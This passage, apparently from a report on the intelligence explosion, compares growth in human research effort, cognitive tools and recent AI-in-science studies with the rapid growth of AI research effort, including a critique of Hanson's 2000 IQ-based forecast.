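These results conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the title suggests, because the two teams define research productivity differently. Suppose 100 researchers add 50 patents a year to a stock of 1,000, and later 200 researchers add 120 a year to a stock of 4,000. Patents per researcher have risen from 0.5 to 0.6. But the stock now grows by 3% a year instead of 5%, even with twice as many researchers, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it has fallen by 70%. In the idea production function with λ equal to 1, ideas per researcher rise whenever β is below 1. Rising patents per researcher are therefore hard to reconcile with the β of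 3.1 for the whole economy, but they would fit a β of 0.5.

*Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* (Porter and Stern, 2000), an older study, found an even more favourable result. It used American patents granted to foreign organisations and found that a country's research productivity, measured in patents, rose in proportion to the ideas it had already discovered, which corresponds to a β of 0.

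All of this depends on patents being a stable measure of ideas. Companies may patent things today that they would not have patented in 1977, which would raise the count without any extra invention. The estimates of how firms respond to extra spending are better evidence than the raw count, because the regressions control for changes that affect every firm, such as looser standards at the patent office. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could be more important than patented ones and may have become rarer. They also suggest that the missing growth may reflect weaker spillovers, with firms benefiting less from one another's ideas. If so, research contributes less to the economy than it used to, even though each firm's own results look healthy.

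Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a similar conclusion without using patent data. Using Census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they estimate that the extra revenue from an extra dollar's worth of research knowledge has doubled since the 1970s. They doubt that research productivity could have fallen by 8 to 10% a year without managers noticing and cutting their research budgets, which grew instead. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a company may pay more for each 1% improvement if its market has grown much larger, as happened with chips.

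The paper attributes flat growth to obsolescence. Better research by one firm also makes its rivals' older products lose value sooner. The paper mentions Nokia, which dropped its low-end smartphones after Apple and Google brought out better ones. A firm can therefore earn a high return on its research without the economy growing any faster, because much of the gain comes at a rival's expense.

The baseline depends little on which explanation is right. An r of about 0.3 for the economy still describes how much growth accompanied the increase in research, whether the obstacle was a shortage of ideas, faster obsolescence or something outside research. The cause matters more when forecasters use r to predict the effect of much more research. If the constraint is that ideas have become "harder to sell", as an essay in the magazine Asterisk puts it, even a huge number of new researchers might add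 little to growth. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws this conclusion for AI researchers.

### Estimates for software

AI systems are software, so the returns to software research are a closer comparison than those for crops or the whole economy. If AI systems supply the research effort themselves, whether r is above or below 1 becomes decisive. The usual measure of software progress is efficiency, the reduction in computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

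Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved continually. Newer versions need less computing to play as well as older ones, so the researchers could compare the program's efficiency between 2013 and 2024 with the work that went into it. They estimate that r is 0.83, meaning each doubling of cumulative effort made Stockfish about 1.8 times as efficient.

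Several estimates for AI followed in 2025. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, at the research organisation Forethought, estimated r for computer vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for computer vision and language models in an essay for the research group Epoch AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the earlier estimates and adds the most recent one.

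| Estimate | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The central estimates are well above the 0.3 for the whole economy and well below the 5 for chips. Most are above 1, but four of the five ranges include values below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses Ho and Whitfill's results to argue that diminishing returns would probably not stop AI progress from accelerating, but warns that the data are limited and the models simplified.

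Tadepalli's calculation depends heavily on a few inputs. It uses the simplest method, which is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli measured effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a continuous rate of 86%. Tadepalli measured the technology's growth by its efficiency, pooling four estimates into a rate of 92% a year. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives 1.07.

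The four estimates range from 9% to 117% a year. The highest uses falling prices to infer how much less computing models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Two others, based on the computing needed to train language and vision models, give 99% and 92%. For the lowest, researchers retrained older types of model with and without individual innovations, and accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But almost all of that gain came from innovations that help more as models get larger. At any fixed size, the improvement was about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year. Dividing the highest and lowest rates by the same growth in staff gives an r of 1.36 and 0.10, respectively.

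Timing adds to the uncertainty, because the method works best when effort and technology have both grown steadily for a long time, and AI companies began hiring at this speed only recently. If progress hasn't caught up with the extra staff, dividing the growth rate of technology by that of effort makes r look too low. Tadepalli also points out that the two growth rates cover different periods, since the price data run only from April 2024 to November 2025.

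The estimate of r could just as plausibly be too high. AI researchers need computers for their experiments, and companies have bought far more of them over the same years. If we count only staff, we attribute to researchers progress that partly came from the computers.

More sophisticated statistical methods can't do much about this. The idea production function has three unknown numbers, θ, λ and β, so fitting it takes at least four measurements of the technology, and more if the data are noisy. Many AI records are barely long enough. Erdil and colleagues report that a model that includes a measure of research effort often fits no better than one that assumes effort has no effect (λ = 0). That assumption is implausible, but the records are too short and too smooth to reject it. Ho and Whitfill's essay concludes that the debate needs experiments.

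## The spread of tools for thinking, from writing to AI assistants

Counts of researchers leave out much of the help that people get from their tools. A biologist who searches a gene database may learn in a minute what once took a week in a library, but she still counts as one researcher. Cognitive tools, which extend thinking, memory or communication, are a large part of effective intelligence. They range from writing and numerals to print, computers and AI assistants.

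A tool's contribution to human abilities depends on how much more its users can do with it and on how long it takes to reach most of them. Suppose a tool lets each user solve a fraction b more problems, and spreads from nobody to everybody over T years. While it spreads, average ability grows by

ln(1 + b) / T

a year. A tool worth 20% adds 0.36% a year if it takes 50 years to spread and 3.6% a year if it takes five. In the second case the growth stops after five years, and the total gain is still 20%.

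The time a tool takes to spread does not affect the long-run growth rate. If inventors produce a new tool every ten years and each raises ability by 20%, ability grows by an average of 1.8% a year, whether each tool takes five years or fifty to reach everyone. A change from slow to fast spreading speeds up growth only while people catch up on tools that were already spreading. Rapid adoption is therefore weak evidence of lasting rapid growth, unless new tools also arrive more often or raise ability by more.

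### Books and readers

Books have the longest record of any cognitive tool. Buringh and van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, estimated how many manuscripts and printed books Western Europe produced from the sixth century to the eighteenth. Output grew by about 1% a year on average, doubling roughly every 70 years. Their totals for individual centuries show that this growth was far from steady:

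| Centuries compared | Growth in output | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6th to 14th | 200-fold | 0.7% a year |
| 14th to 16th | 80-fold | 2.2% a year |
| 16th to 18th | 4.5-fold | 0.8% a year |

Johannes Gutenberg's press, which dates from around 1450, falls in the middle row. In 1550, Western Europe produced about three million books, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century. Once printing was established, growth fell back almost to its medieval rate, as one would expect after a single large improvement like the one-off invention in Hanson's example.

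The medieval figures are rough because few manuscripts survive from some regions and periods, and Buringh and van Zanden had to correct for this. They counted individual manuscripts but counted printed books by new title or edition, as Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* explains, so the number of printed copies also depends on the typical print run. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, which looked for the effect of the press in the same data, reports that early prices are too sparse to be useful and that Buringh and van Zanden attribute most of the variation before printing to factors other than innovation. They collected figures on towns and universities to explain it. More towns and universities meant more buyers, so medieval book output is a better indicator of the size of the literate population than of the quality of its tools.

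Estimates of early literacy come largely from the same figures. According to Baselight's summary, *Charting the "Rise of the West"* estimates the number of readers from books per person, book prices and an assumed price elasticity of 1.4. With this elasticity, halving the price of books makes each reader buy about 2.6 times as many. If purchases per person rose tenfold while prices halved, the share of people who read must have risen by a factor of 10/2.6, or about 3.8. An elasticity of 1 would give a factor of 5.

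Literacy in Britain rose from about 5% in the late fifteenth century to a little over half in the eighteenth, which by this method is growth of 0.9% a year. The share of adults worldwide who can read rose from roughly 12% in 1820 to 87% two centuries later, or 1.0% a year. Both rates are moderate, and the second cannot last much longer because the share cannot pass 100%.

### From decades to months

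Economists have data on the spread of many technologies over the last two hundred years. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 of them, including steamships, electricity, telephones and computers, in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

A technology's arrival in a country is weak evidence of how many people there use it. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, measured these separately. When they plotted the use of one technology over time, the curves for different countries had much the same shape, but some started later and some stayed lower. They used the horizontal shift to measure the delay before the technology arrived, and the vertical shift to measure how intensively people used it afterwards.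 Over two centuries, the delays in poor countries got closer to those in rich ones, while the gap in intensity of use widened. The later version, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), covers 25 technologies in 139 countries.

Differences between countries shrink over the life of a typical technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) estimates the average rate at 4% a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. The rate was three times as high for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

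Recent tools for thinking have spread faster still. The US Census Bureau has figures for home computers, and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has them for the internet. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans about generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. The newest figures come from a survey of quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). Economists at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked them about coding agents, AI programs that write and run code with little supervision.

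| Tool and group | Period | Share using it | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home computers, US households | 1984–2000 | 8% to 51% | 12% a year |
| Internet, world population | 2005–2025 | 16% to 74% | 8% a year |
| Generative AI, US adults under 65 | August 2024 to August 2025 | 45% to 55% | 20% a year |
| Coding agents, quantitative social scientists | March to October 2026 | 20% to 40% | 119% a year |

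The rows are not strictly comparable, because growth in any share slows as it approaches 100% and because social scientists are a small and well-equipped group. Bick and his colleagues compared the tools more fairly by looking at each one about three years after its first mass-market version. By then, about 20% of American adults of working age were using a personal computer, 30% the internet and 55% generative AI. Generative AI probably spread faster partly because it runs on phones, computers and networks that people already had, whereas a household in 1984 had to spend a month's wages or more on a personal computer.

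According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT had reached about a tenth of the world's adults by July 2025, less than three years after its release. Many of these users want help with everyday matters, and nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, looking for information, or writing. These uses may well make people more capable, but adoption figures don't measure by how much.

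### What changed when people got a new tool

Measuring the effect of a tool is harder than measuring its spread, because the people who adopt it first usually differ from everyone else. A rich trading city was more likely to attract a printer in 1480, but it might have grown quickly without one. A few studies have found ways to deal with this problem.

Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) compared European cities that had a printing press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. Before printing, the two groups had grown at about the same rate. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with presses grew about 60% faster. Because presses might have gone to cities that were already likely to grow, Dittmar also used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. The first printers kept their methods fairly secret and spread out from Mainz, so nearby cities tended to get presses early regardless of their growth prospects.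 This test also showed a large benefit from printing. Dittmar thought that printed manuals of arithmetic and bookkeeping had helped merchants in particular.

Even this effect is small when spread over a century. If a city without a press grew by 30% in that time, a city growing 60% faster would have grown by 48%, a difference of only 0.13 percentage points a year. Some of the extra growth must also have come from migrants who would otherwise have gone to another city, which was no gain for Western Europe as a whole. Economists who had looked for an effect of printing on national income or productivity had not found one.

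BITNET, an early computer network started in 1981, let universities exchange messages and files. Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb (2008) used papers from seven leading engineering journals to compare how often researchers at two universities wrote together before and after both had joined. Connection raised collaboration by about 40% on average. Middle-ranked universities gained most, especially those close to a top-ranked one, which suggests that researchers used the network to divide up work with people they could also meet. The study offers little evidence on whether the extra joint papers contained better engineering than the researchers would have done separately.

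In an experiment, Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley (2018) commissioned new Wikipedia articles, mostly on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover, and published a randomly chosen half. They compared the wording of later journal papers with both the published and unpublished articles. The wording of papers on the published topics shifted toward that of the articles by the equivalent of about one word in 300. The older papers that the articles cited also gained citations.

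Because the articles that appeared were chosen at random, this study gives the most convincing evidence of cause and effect of the three. It is also the furthest from problem-solving, since a chemist can borrow a phrase from an encyclopaedia without making better use of the idea. An effect of one word in 300 is still impressive for an article that costs a few hundred dollars to write. None of the three studies measured how much harder a problem people could solve with the tool, so they show that cognitive tools help but don't provide a value for b.

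### Engelbart's plan to compound the gains

People could raise their abilities repeatedly if they used each cognitive tool to build the next one. Douglas Engelbart spent his career on this idea. His 1962 report treated devices, language, methods and training as four ways to improve thinking, and he wanted to work on all of them together. He sought a whole way of working rather than "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations" (quoted in Nielsen 2015). His team at the Stanford Research Institute in California practised what he called bootstrapping by writing and organising its own software with the tools it was developing, so that each improvement would speed up work on the next.

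The team was highly inventive. At a 1968 demonstration in San Francisco, it showed about a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with interactive text, hypertext links and video conferencing. Yet its lead did not keep growing, as it would have with strong compounding. Other groups took up its ideas over the following decades.

Hanson used this history in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He described an imaginary company, UberTool, that planned to use its tools to improve one another so quickly that it could more or less take over the world. He thought Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart never expected to take over the world, but he saw earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could improve one another, correctly predicted what many of them would look like, and had a skilled team working on them for years. Hanson thought people should be sceptical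 of similar plans because even this small group only stayed roughly level with the rest of the industry. His explanation was that a useful tool needs a few big ideas but also thousands of small improvements, which come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied, much as he had in 1998, that Engelbart's loop was too weak to test the idea, because programmers still did most of the work with unchanged brains. If, for example, a programmer spent a fifth of the day typing, filing and looking things up, tools that cut this time to nothing would make the programmer only 25% faster, and improving those tools further would add nothing.

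Both explanations fit the case but have different implications for AI. If Yudkowsky is right, a tool that takes over the thinking as well could produce a much stronger loop. Hanson's explanation would still apply to such a tool, at least until AI systems could supply the thousands of small improvements.

One project is also a small sample, and it did not test Engelbart's whole plan. According to Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart*, Engelbart was asked in 2010 how many of his ideas had been put into practice and answered, half-joking, "3.6%". The wider computer industry is better evidence of compounding, since engineers use chips to design the next generation of chips. But Moore's law also needed ever more researchers, so the tools alone were not enough.

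### AI assistants in science

In the autumn of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of how scientists use AI, based on records from the company's own product. The companies therefore had an interest in the results, but the records show what scientists do with AI in far more detail than earlier surveys could.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) carried out the Google study in *AI in Science* with help from the research group MIT FutureTech. They combined about 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, and a survey of 637 scientists. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They used general models mostly for coding, analysis and manuscripts, and specialised ones for predictions and data in their own field. On average, they said AI saved them nearly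 seven hours a week, and most of that time went back into research.

For a scientist who works 45 hours a week, saving seven hours leaves room for about 18% more work. However, Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it verifying what the AI produced. Subtracting a quarter of the saved time reduces the gain from 18% to 13%. Hardly any scientists had such assistants before the end of 2022, so the gain built up over almost four years, at 3 to 4% a year.

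That rate is probably too high for scientists as a whole. It comes from people's own estimates of the time they saved, and Hall notes that the survey recruited from online panels, which may overrepresent heavy AI users. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that all the respondents were in the United States or Britain.

Saving scientists time also does not necessarily produce more discoveries. About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses. A biologist who gets a prediction about a protein, for example, has to make the protein and test it, whereas a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules. Respondents also reported a shift towards safer questions. If that is widespread, AI could increase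 the number of results while lowering their average importance, and a count of papers would not show the decline.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Scientists often asked ChatGPT to suggest broad directions for research, but for specific questions they usually brought their own idea and asked ChatGPT to criticise or refine it. They followed up on about a third of requests, more often when the task called for greater expertise. In a survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but people who sign up for a research plan are likely to be optimistic about AI.

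Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. To protect users' privacy, an AI model sorted the sessions by field and task, and the researchers saw only the labels. In a test on artificial transcripts, the model chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time, so the results for broad categories are more reliable than those for single tasks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) compares the share of sessions with Anthropic's estimates of how scientists divide their research time:

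| Activity | Share of research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In an accompanying survey, 528 scientists ranked ideas first and data gathering second in importance for research results, so AI is used least where they think it would matter most. The mismatch may be smaller than it seems, because scientists can come up with ideas during a session that the model labels as data analysis.

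Anthropic's researchers also modelled how much research output could rise on a fixed budget. They present the results as scenarios, not forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives these figures:

| Field | Today's AI, widely adopted | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

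The gap between fields comes mainly from laboratory work, which takes up about 40% of researchers' time in subjects such as chemistry and biology. If that work could not be reduced and everything else took no time, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5. The model's figure of three to four must therefore rest on further assumptions, perhaps that scientists can replace some experiments with better planning or analysis. The model also leaves out much of the cost of equipment and materials, and it does not account for the quality of the extra hypotheses.

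The growth rates these gains imply depend on how long adoption takes. If today's AI took ten years to reach every researcher, the gains in the first column would amount to about 7% a year in computing and statistics and 3.4% in chemistry. If it took five years, the rates would double but last half as long.

A randomised trial has found much less so far. Anthropic's economists gave 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents two months of free access to Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Anthropic reports that those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. Random assignment makes this better evidence than any of the surveys, but the difference in AI use between the groups was modest because many people in the control group used AI too. For example, 34% of those with free access used it for data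 cleaning, against 25% of the others. Social science papers also often take years, so the additional projects may still turn into papers.

Even a real doubling of research output would have a limited effect on the economy if ideas are as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues estimate. With their β of 3.1, a one-time doubling of every researcher's output would eventually leave technology about 25% more advanced than it would otherwise have been (2^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.25). A 16-fold increase would leave it about 2.4 times as advanced. Codreanu and colleagues raise the possibility that AI is an "invention of a method of invention", a tool that speeds up discovery itself and so raises growth for a long time. AI would have to keep improving to do this, because the extra growth from a fixed gain in research output soon fades as problems get harder.

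## Combining the evidence into a baseline rate

Most modern records of human problem-solving have grown by between 1 and 5% a year. Average test scores appear to have grown far more slowly, but only if one treats a rise from 100 to 103 as a 3% gain. The main candidates for a baseline, from slowest to fastest, are:

| Measure | Growth a year | Doubling time | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
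| Average test scores | 0.3% | 230 years | 1909–2013 | IQ has no true zero |
| Total factor productivity | 1.25–1.5% | 46–55 years | 1930–2015 | Misses ideas that don't raise output |
| Output per person, leading economies | 2% | 35 years | Since 1900 | Includes growth from investment in familiar equipment |
| World output | 3.6% | 19 years | 2000–2019 | Includes population growth and poor countries catching up |
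| Research effort, adjusted for skill | 4–4.3% | 16–18 years | 1930–2015 | Measures work, not results |
| Number of researchers | 4.4% | 16 years | 2015–2023 | Short record, and definitions vary |
| Scientific publications | 5% | 14 years | 1952–2018 | Minor papers count as much as major ones |

World economic growth has slowed since 2019. The United Nations estimates growth of 3.0% for 2025 and forecasts 2.5% for 2026, according to Zawya's *UN cuts global growth forecast to 2.5%, blames Middle East crisis*. At 2.5% a year, the world economy would take 28 years to double.

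### How fast human research effort grows

The number of researchers worldwide grew by an average of 4.4% a year between 2015 and 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). It rose from 1,141 to 1,486 full-time-equivalent researchers per million people. With a world population of about 8.1 billion, that is roughly 12 million researchers in 2023. Research spending grew slightly faster, by 4.9% a year after inflation.

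Other definitions give very different totals. *How many Researchers are there in the World* (Haak, Ayan and Ginther, 2021) gives 14 million full-time equivalents, but 97 million people who do some research as a main or secondary part of their job. The choice of definition matters little for a growth rate as long as it stays the same. But *Number of scientists worldwide reaches 8.8M*, a news article about an earlier UNESCO report, gives 8.8 million for 2018, and combining that figure with the 12 million for 2023 implies growth of about 6% a year. If growth was 4.4% a year, the 2018 total consistent with the 2023 figure would be 9.7 million, so much of the apparent extra growth probably comes from revisions to the data.

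In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the supply of effective researchers grows by at most 4% a year, while they estimate that AI research effort is growing 25-fold a year. They rounded the 4% down for simplicity from Bloom and colleagues' average of 4.3% for 1930 to 2015, so it is an approximate average, not an upper limit. The 4.3% figure comes from American data, but the UN's worldwide count gives nearly the same rate for a different period, so about 4% is a fairly safe estimate.

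That pace will be hard to keep up. Population growth contributed about one percentage point of the 4.4%, and the rest came from a rising share of people who work in research. World population growth is down to 0.83% in 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population*. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The share of people who are researchers has more room to grow. Europe and Northern America have 4,358 researchers per million people, about three times the world average. If the world's share keeps rising at its recent pace of 3.3% a year, it will reach that level in about 33 years. Growth would then depend on raising the share above what rich countries have today. Much of the recent increase came from Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, where the number of researchers grew by 5.7% a year, compared with 2.9% in Europe and Northern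 America.

### Inputs and outputs

The number of researchers is the population times the share of people who do research, so its growth rate is the sum of those two growth rates. Adding the growth of technology as well, for a total of 5 or 6% a year, would count the same progress twice, because research effort produces the better technology.

The idea production function connects the two rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ, which allows for effort lost when people work in parallel, at 0.75, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. Technology then grows at

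(0.75 / 2.4) × 4% = 1.25% a year.

The 1.25% growth in research results comes from the 4% growth in research, so adding the two rates would combine an input with its output. Their average, about 2.6%, would not describe the growth of either one. Publications have grown mainly because there are more scientists, so adding their growth to the growth in researchers would mostly count the same increase twice.

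Test scores provide a rough check on input growth. In the middle of the twentieth century, the share of people above a fixed high level of ability may have grown by 2 or 3% a year, and population by 1 or 2%. The number of very able people would then have grown by 3 to 5% a year, about as fast as research effort. Much of this talent is already in the count of researchers, so this is a second estimate of how fast the supply of talent grew.

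### Why some records look linear and others exponential

Part of the disagreement arises because some of the records have changed too little to show whether growth was linear or exponential. Suppose the average test score rises from 100 to 130 over a century. Halfway through, it would be 115 if growth were linear and 114 if it were exponential. Test scores are not nearly accurate enough to detect a one-point difference between generations. The scientific literature grew about 27-fold between 1952 and 2018. Linear growth would have made it 14 times its original size by the midpoint, and exponential growth only about five times. That difference is large enough to detect, and publication counts fit exponential growth better.

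The choice of scale also matters. If a score rises by a fixed number of points each time some input doubles, exponential growth in the input produces a straight line. For example, *Trends in AI* reports that Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The index's steady rise doesn't mean that AI progress is linear in every sense, just as the linear rise in IQ doesn't mean that human progress is.

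The number of researchers, the number of papers and economic output all have a true zero, but only economic output comes close to measuring results. IQ has no true zero, which caused problems in the earliest known attempt to calculate a baseline explicitly.

### Hanson's calculation of October 2000

On a mailing list in October 2000, Dan Fabulich suggested that a linear increase in intelligence might require an exponentially growing number of computations, which would slow progress. He added that, for all anyone knew, the reverse might be true. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Intelligence increase*, replied that the Flynn effect provided data on the question.

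He assumed that a person's intelligence depends on all the computation humanity has done so far, raised to some power k:

IQ = constant × (total computation)^k.

If IQ and computation both grow exponentially, k is the growth rate of IQ divided by the growth rate of computation. Hanson took IQ growth to be about 3% a year. As stand-ins for computation he tried population, which grew 1.5% a year, and world output, which grew 4%, and he reported values for k of about 1.4 and 0.5. He then supposed that computers come to do most of the world's computing and that their total computation doubles every two years. IQ would then double every 2/k years, which is 1.4 years using population and four years using world output. He called this a dramatic speed-up, but still far slower than super-minds appearing overnight.

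The arithmetic is wrong in two places. Dividing 3% by 1.5% gives 2, not 1.4, and dividing it by 4% gives 0.75, not 0.5. His exponents would fit IQ growth of about 2% a year. The 3% is a larger mistake, because three points a decade from a base of 100 is 3% a decade, or 0.3% a year.

The table below corrects both mistakes and adds a more recent growth rate for computing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Each cell gives the result for population, then for world output.

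| Version | k | IQ doubling time if computing doubles every 2 years | If it doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's published exponents | 1.4 and 0.5 | 1.4 and 4 years | 0.5 and 1.5 years |
| His stated inputs, divided correctly | 2 and 0.75 | 1 and 2.7 years | 0.4 and 1 year |
| IQ growth of 0.3% a year | 0.2 and 0.075 | 10 and 27 years | 3.8 and 10 years |

Correcting the mistakes makes the forecast about seven times slower, and updating the computing figure then makes it nearly three times faster. Other measures of computing would change it further. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which shortens the last two doubling times to about three and eight years. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which would shorten those doubling times to about two and six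 years.

None of these results is reliable. Hanson's formula uses the running total of humanity's computation "so far", but he put in the growth rates of current population and output. A running total grows as fast as the yearly additions only after a long period of steady growth, and population growth had been accelerating for centuries. Kremer's population estimates since 10,000 BC, extended to 2000, imply that people had lived a combined 0.9 trillion years or so by 1900 and 1.2 trillion by 2000, which is growth of only about 0.3% a year. With IQ growth of 0.3%, k is then about 1, and the doubling time falls from ten years to about two. Hanson's original answer of 1.4 years was therefore not far from what his formula gives for population, but only because the errors largely cancel. Starting the count earlier than 10,000 BC would change the answer again.

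The forecast also extrapolates a weak pattern far beyond the data. Population grew about fourfold in the twentieth century, while computing that doubles every nine months grows about 10,000-fold in a decade. It is also unclear what a doubled IQ would mean, because a score of 200 is more than six standard deviations above average, and no test has been normed on enough people to define scores that high. Hanson remarked that the IQ graph looked linear and that, if it was, future growth should also be linear, though faster. With nine-month doublings, the linear version predicts that IQ would rise about 18 points a year using population and 7 using world output.

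Peter McCluskey (2000) raised a more basic objection. He argued that IQ tests mostly measure what people can do alone, so he found it hard to believe that the computing done by the rest of humanity affected the scores. Hanson answered that natural selection had too little time to raise scores, so social influences must affect them, but he granted that this could be wrong. The later comparison of Norwegian brothers supports Hanson's point about natural selection, since it found that the environment caused both the rise and the decline in scores. But better food and schooling can raise scores whether or not humanity does more thinking in total. Many things grew steadily during the twentieth century, and dividing one growth rate by another doesn't show that either caused the other.

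McCluskey also doubted that the Flynn effect could predict anything about machines. Hanson thought AIs would learn at much the same speed and in much the same way as people. AIs might redesign their own hardware and code, but he expected few big gains after the first easy ones. He offered no data for this, although the whole forecast depends on it.

One of his conclusions does not depend on the exponents. He argued that a small laboratory was unlikely to reach superintelligence suddenly on its own, because it would do only a tiny fraction of the world's computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* partly supports him, since the top laboratories still don't use most of the world's AI computing power. But OpenAI's share grew in 2025, when its computing power increased about fourfold while the world's tripled.

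### A defensible range

A reasonable baseline for growth in modern human problem-solving is 1 to 5% a year, or a doubling every 14 to 70 years. The amount of research people do grows by around 4 or 5% a year, which is the right comparison for growth in the total research effort of AI systems. The technology and output per person that result from this research grow by 1 to 2% a year.

The range is not based on growth before 1500 because societies then had no large research profession, and the people building AI work in a society that does. Including that earlier period, when growth averaged below 0.1% a year, could justify a lower range. Computer chips, which improved by 35% a year, could justify a much higher one, but they are an exceptional case, and a baseline drawn from the fastest-improving technology would be a poor measure of human problem-solving in general.

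The 4% rate for research effort is probably too low for recent decades, because a count of researchers leaves out most of the help they get from their tools. If computers and the internet doubled what each researcher could do between 1980 and 2020, they added 1.7 percentage points a year, for a total of about 6%. Even a tenfold gain would have brought the total to only about 10%. A growing profession may also recruit less able people, which would make 4% too high, but the adjustment for skill removes part of that bias. As a forecast for the next fifty years without further help from AI, 4% is more likely to be too high, because population growth is slowing and the share of people in research cannot keep rising at its present rate.

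## How fast AI has improved, measured against that baseline

AI has improved many times faster than human problem-solving, which has grown 1 to 5% a year, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what one measures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the boldest comparison, between 4% annual growth in human research effort and 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort. It measures AI research effort as the number of human researchers who would contribute as much as the AI systems do. The paper infers that AI could produce a century of technical progress in a decade.

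### From more copies to a century in a decade

The 25-fold estimate is the product of two trends. The first is that models of a given ability get cheaper to run. When GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, it cost $20 to process a million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop, or roughly tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse support this figure with data on training. The computing used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance threefold a year. Together, these multiply to more than tenfold a year.

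The second trend is that the computing available to run models grows about 2.5-fold a year. If developers used both gains entirely to run more copies of a model of fixed ability, they could run 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many copies each year.

If AI research effort catches up with human research effort and the trends continue, total effort would be twice the human level at that point, 26 times the human level a year later, and 626 times after two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect shortages of power and chips to end this growth within a decade or so. They think the gains in training computing, algorithms and computing for running models, multiplied together, could reach 100-billion-fold by then, an average of about 12-fold a year.

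The idea production function shows how much of this a century in a decade would require. With their values (λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and technology growing at 1.25% a year), a century of ordinary progress multiplies technology by e^1.25, or about 3.5. If research effort jumps to a multiple m of today's level and stays there, getting the same progress in ten years requires

e^(2.4 × 1.25) − 1 = 2.4 × 0.0125 × 10 × m^0.75,

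which gives an m of about 250. Progress ten times as fast takes far more than ten times the effort. If effort instead started at today's level and grew steadily, growth of 2.2-fold a year would be enough.

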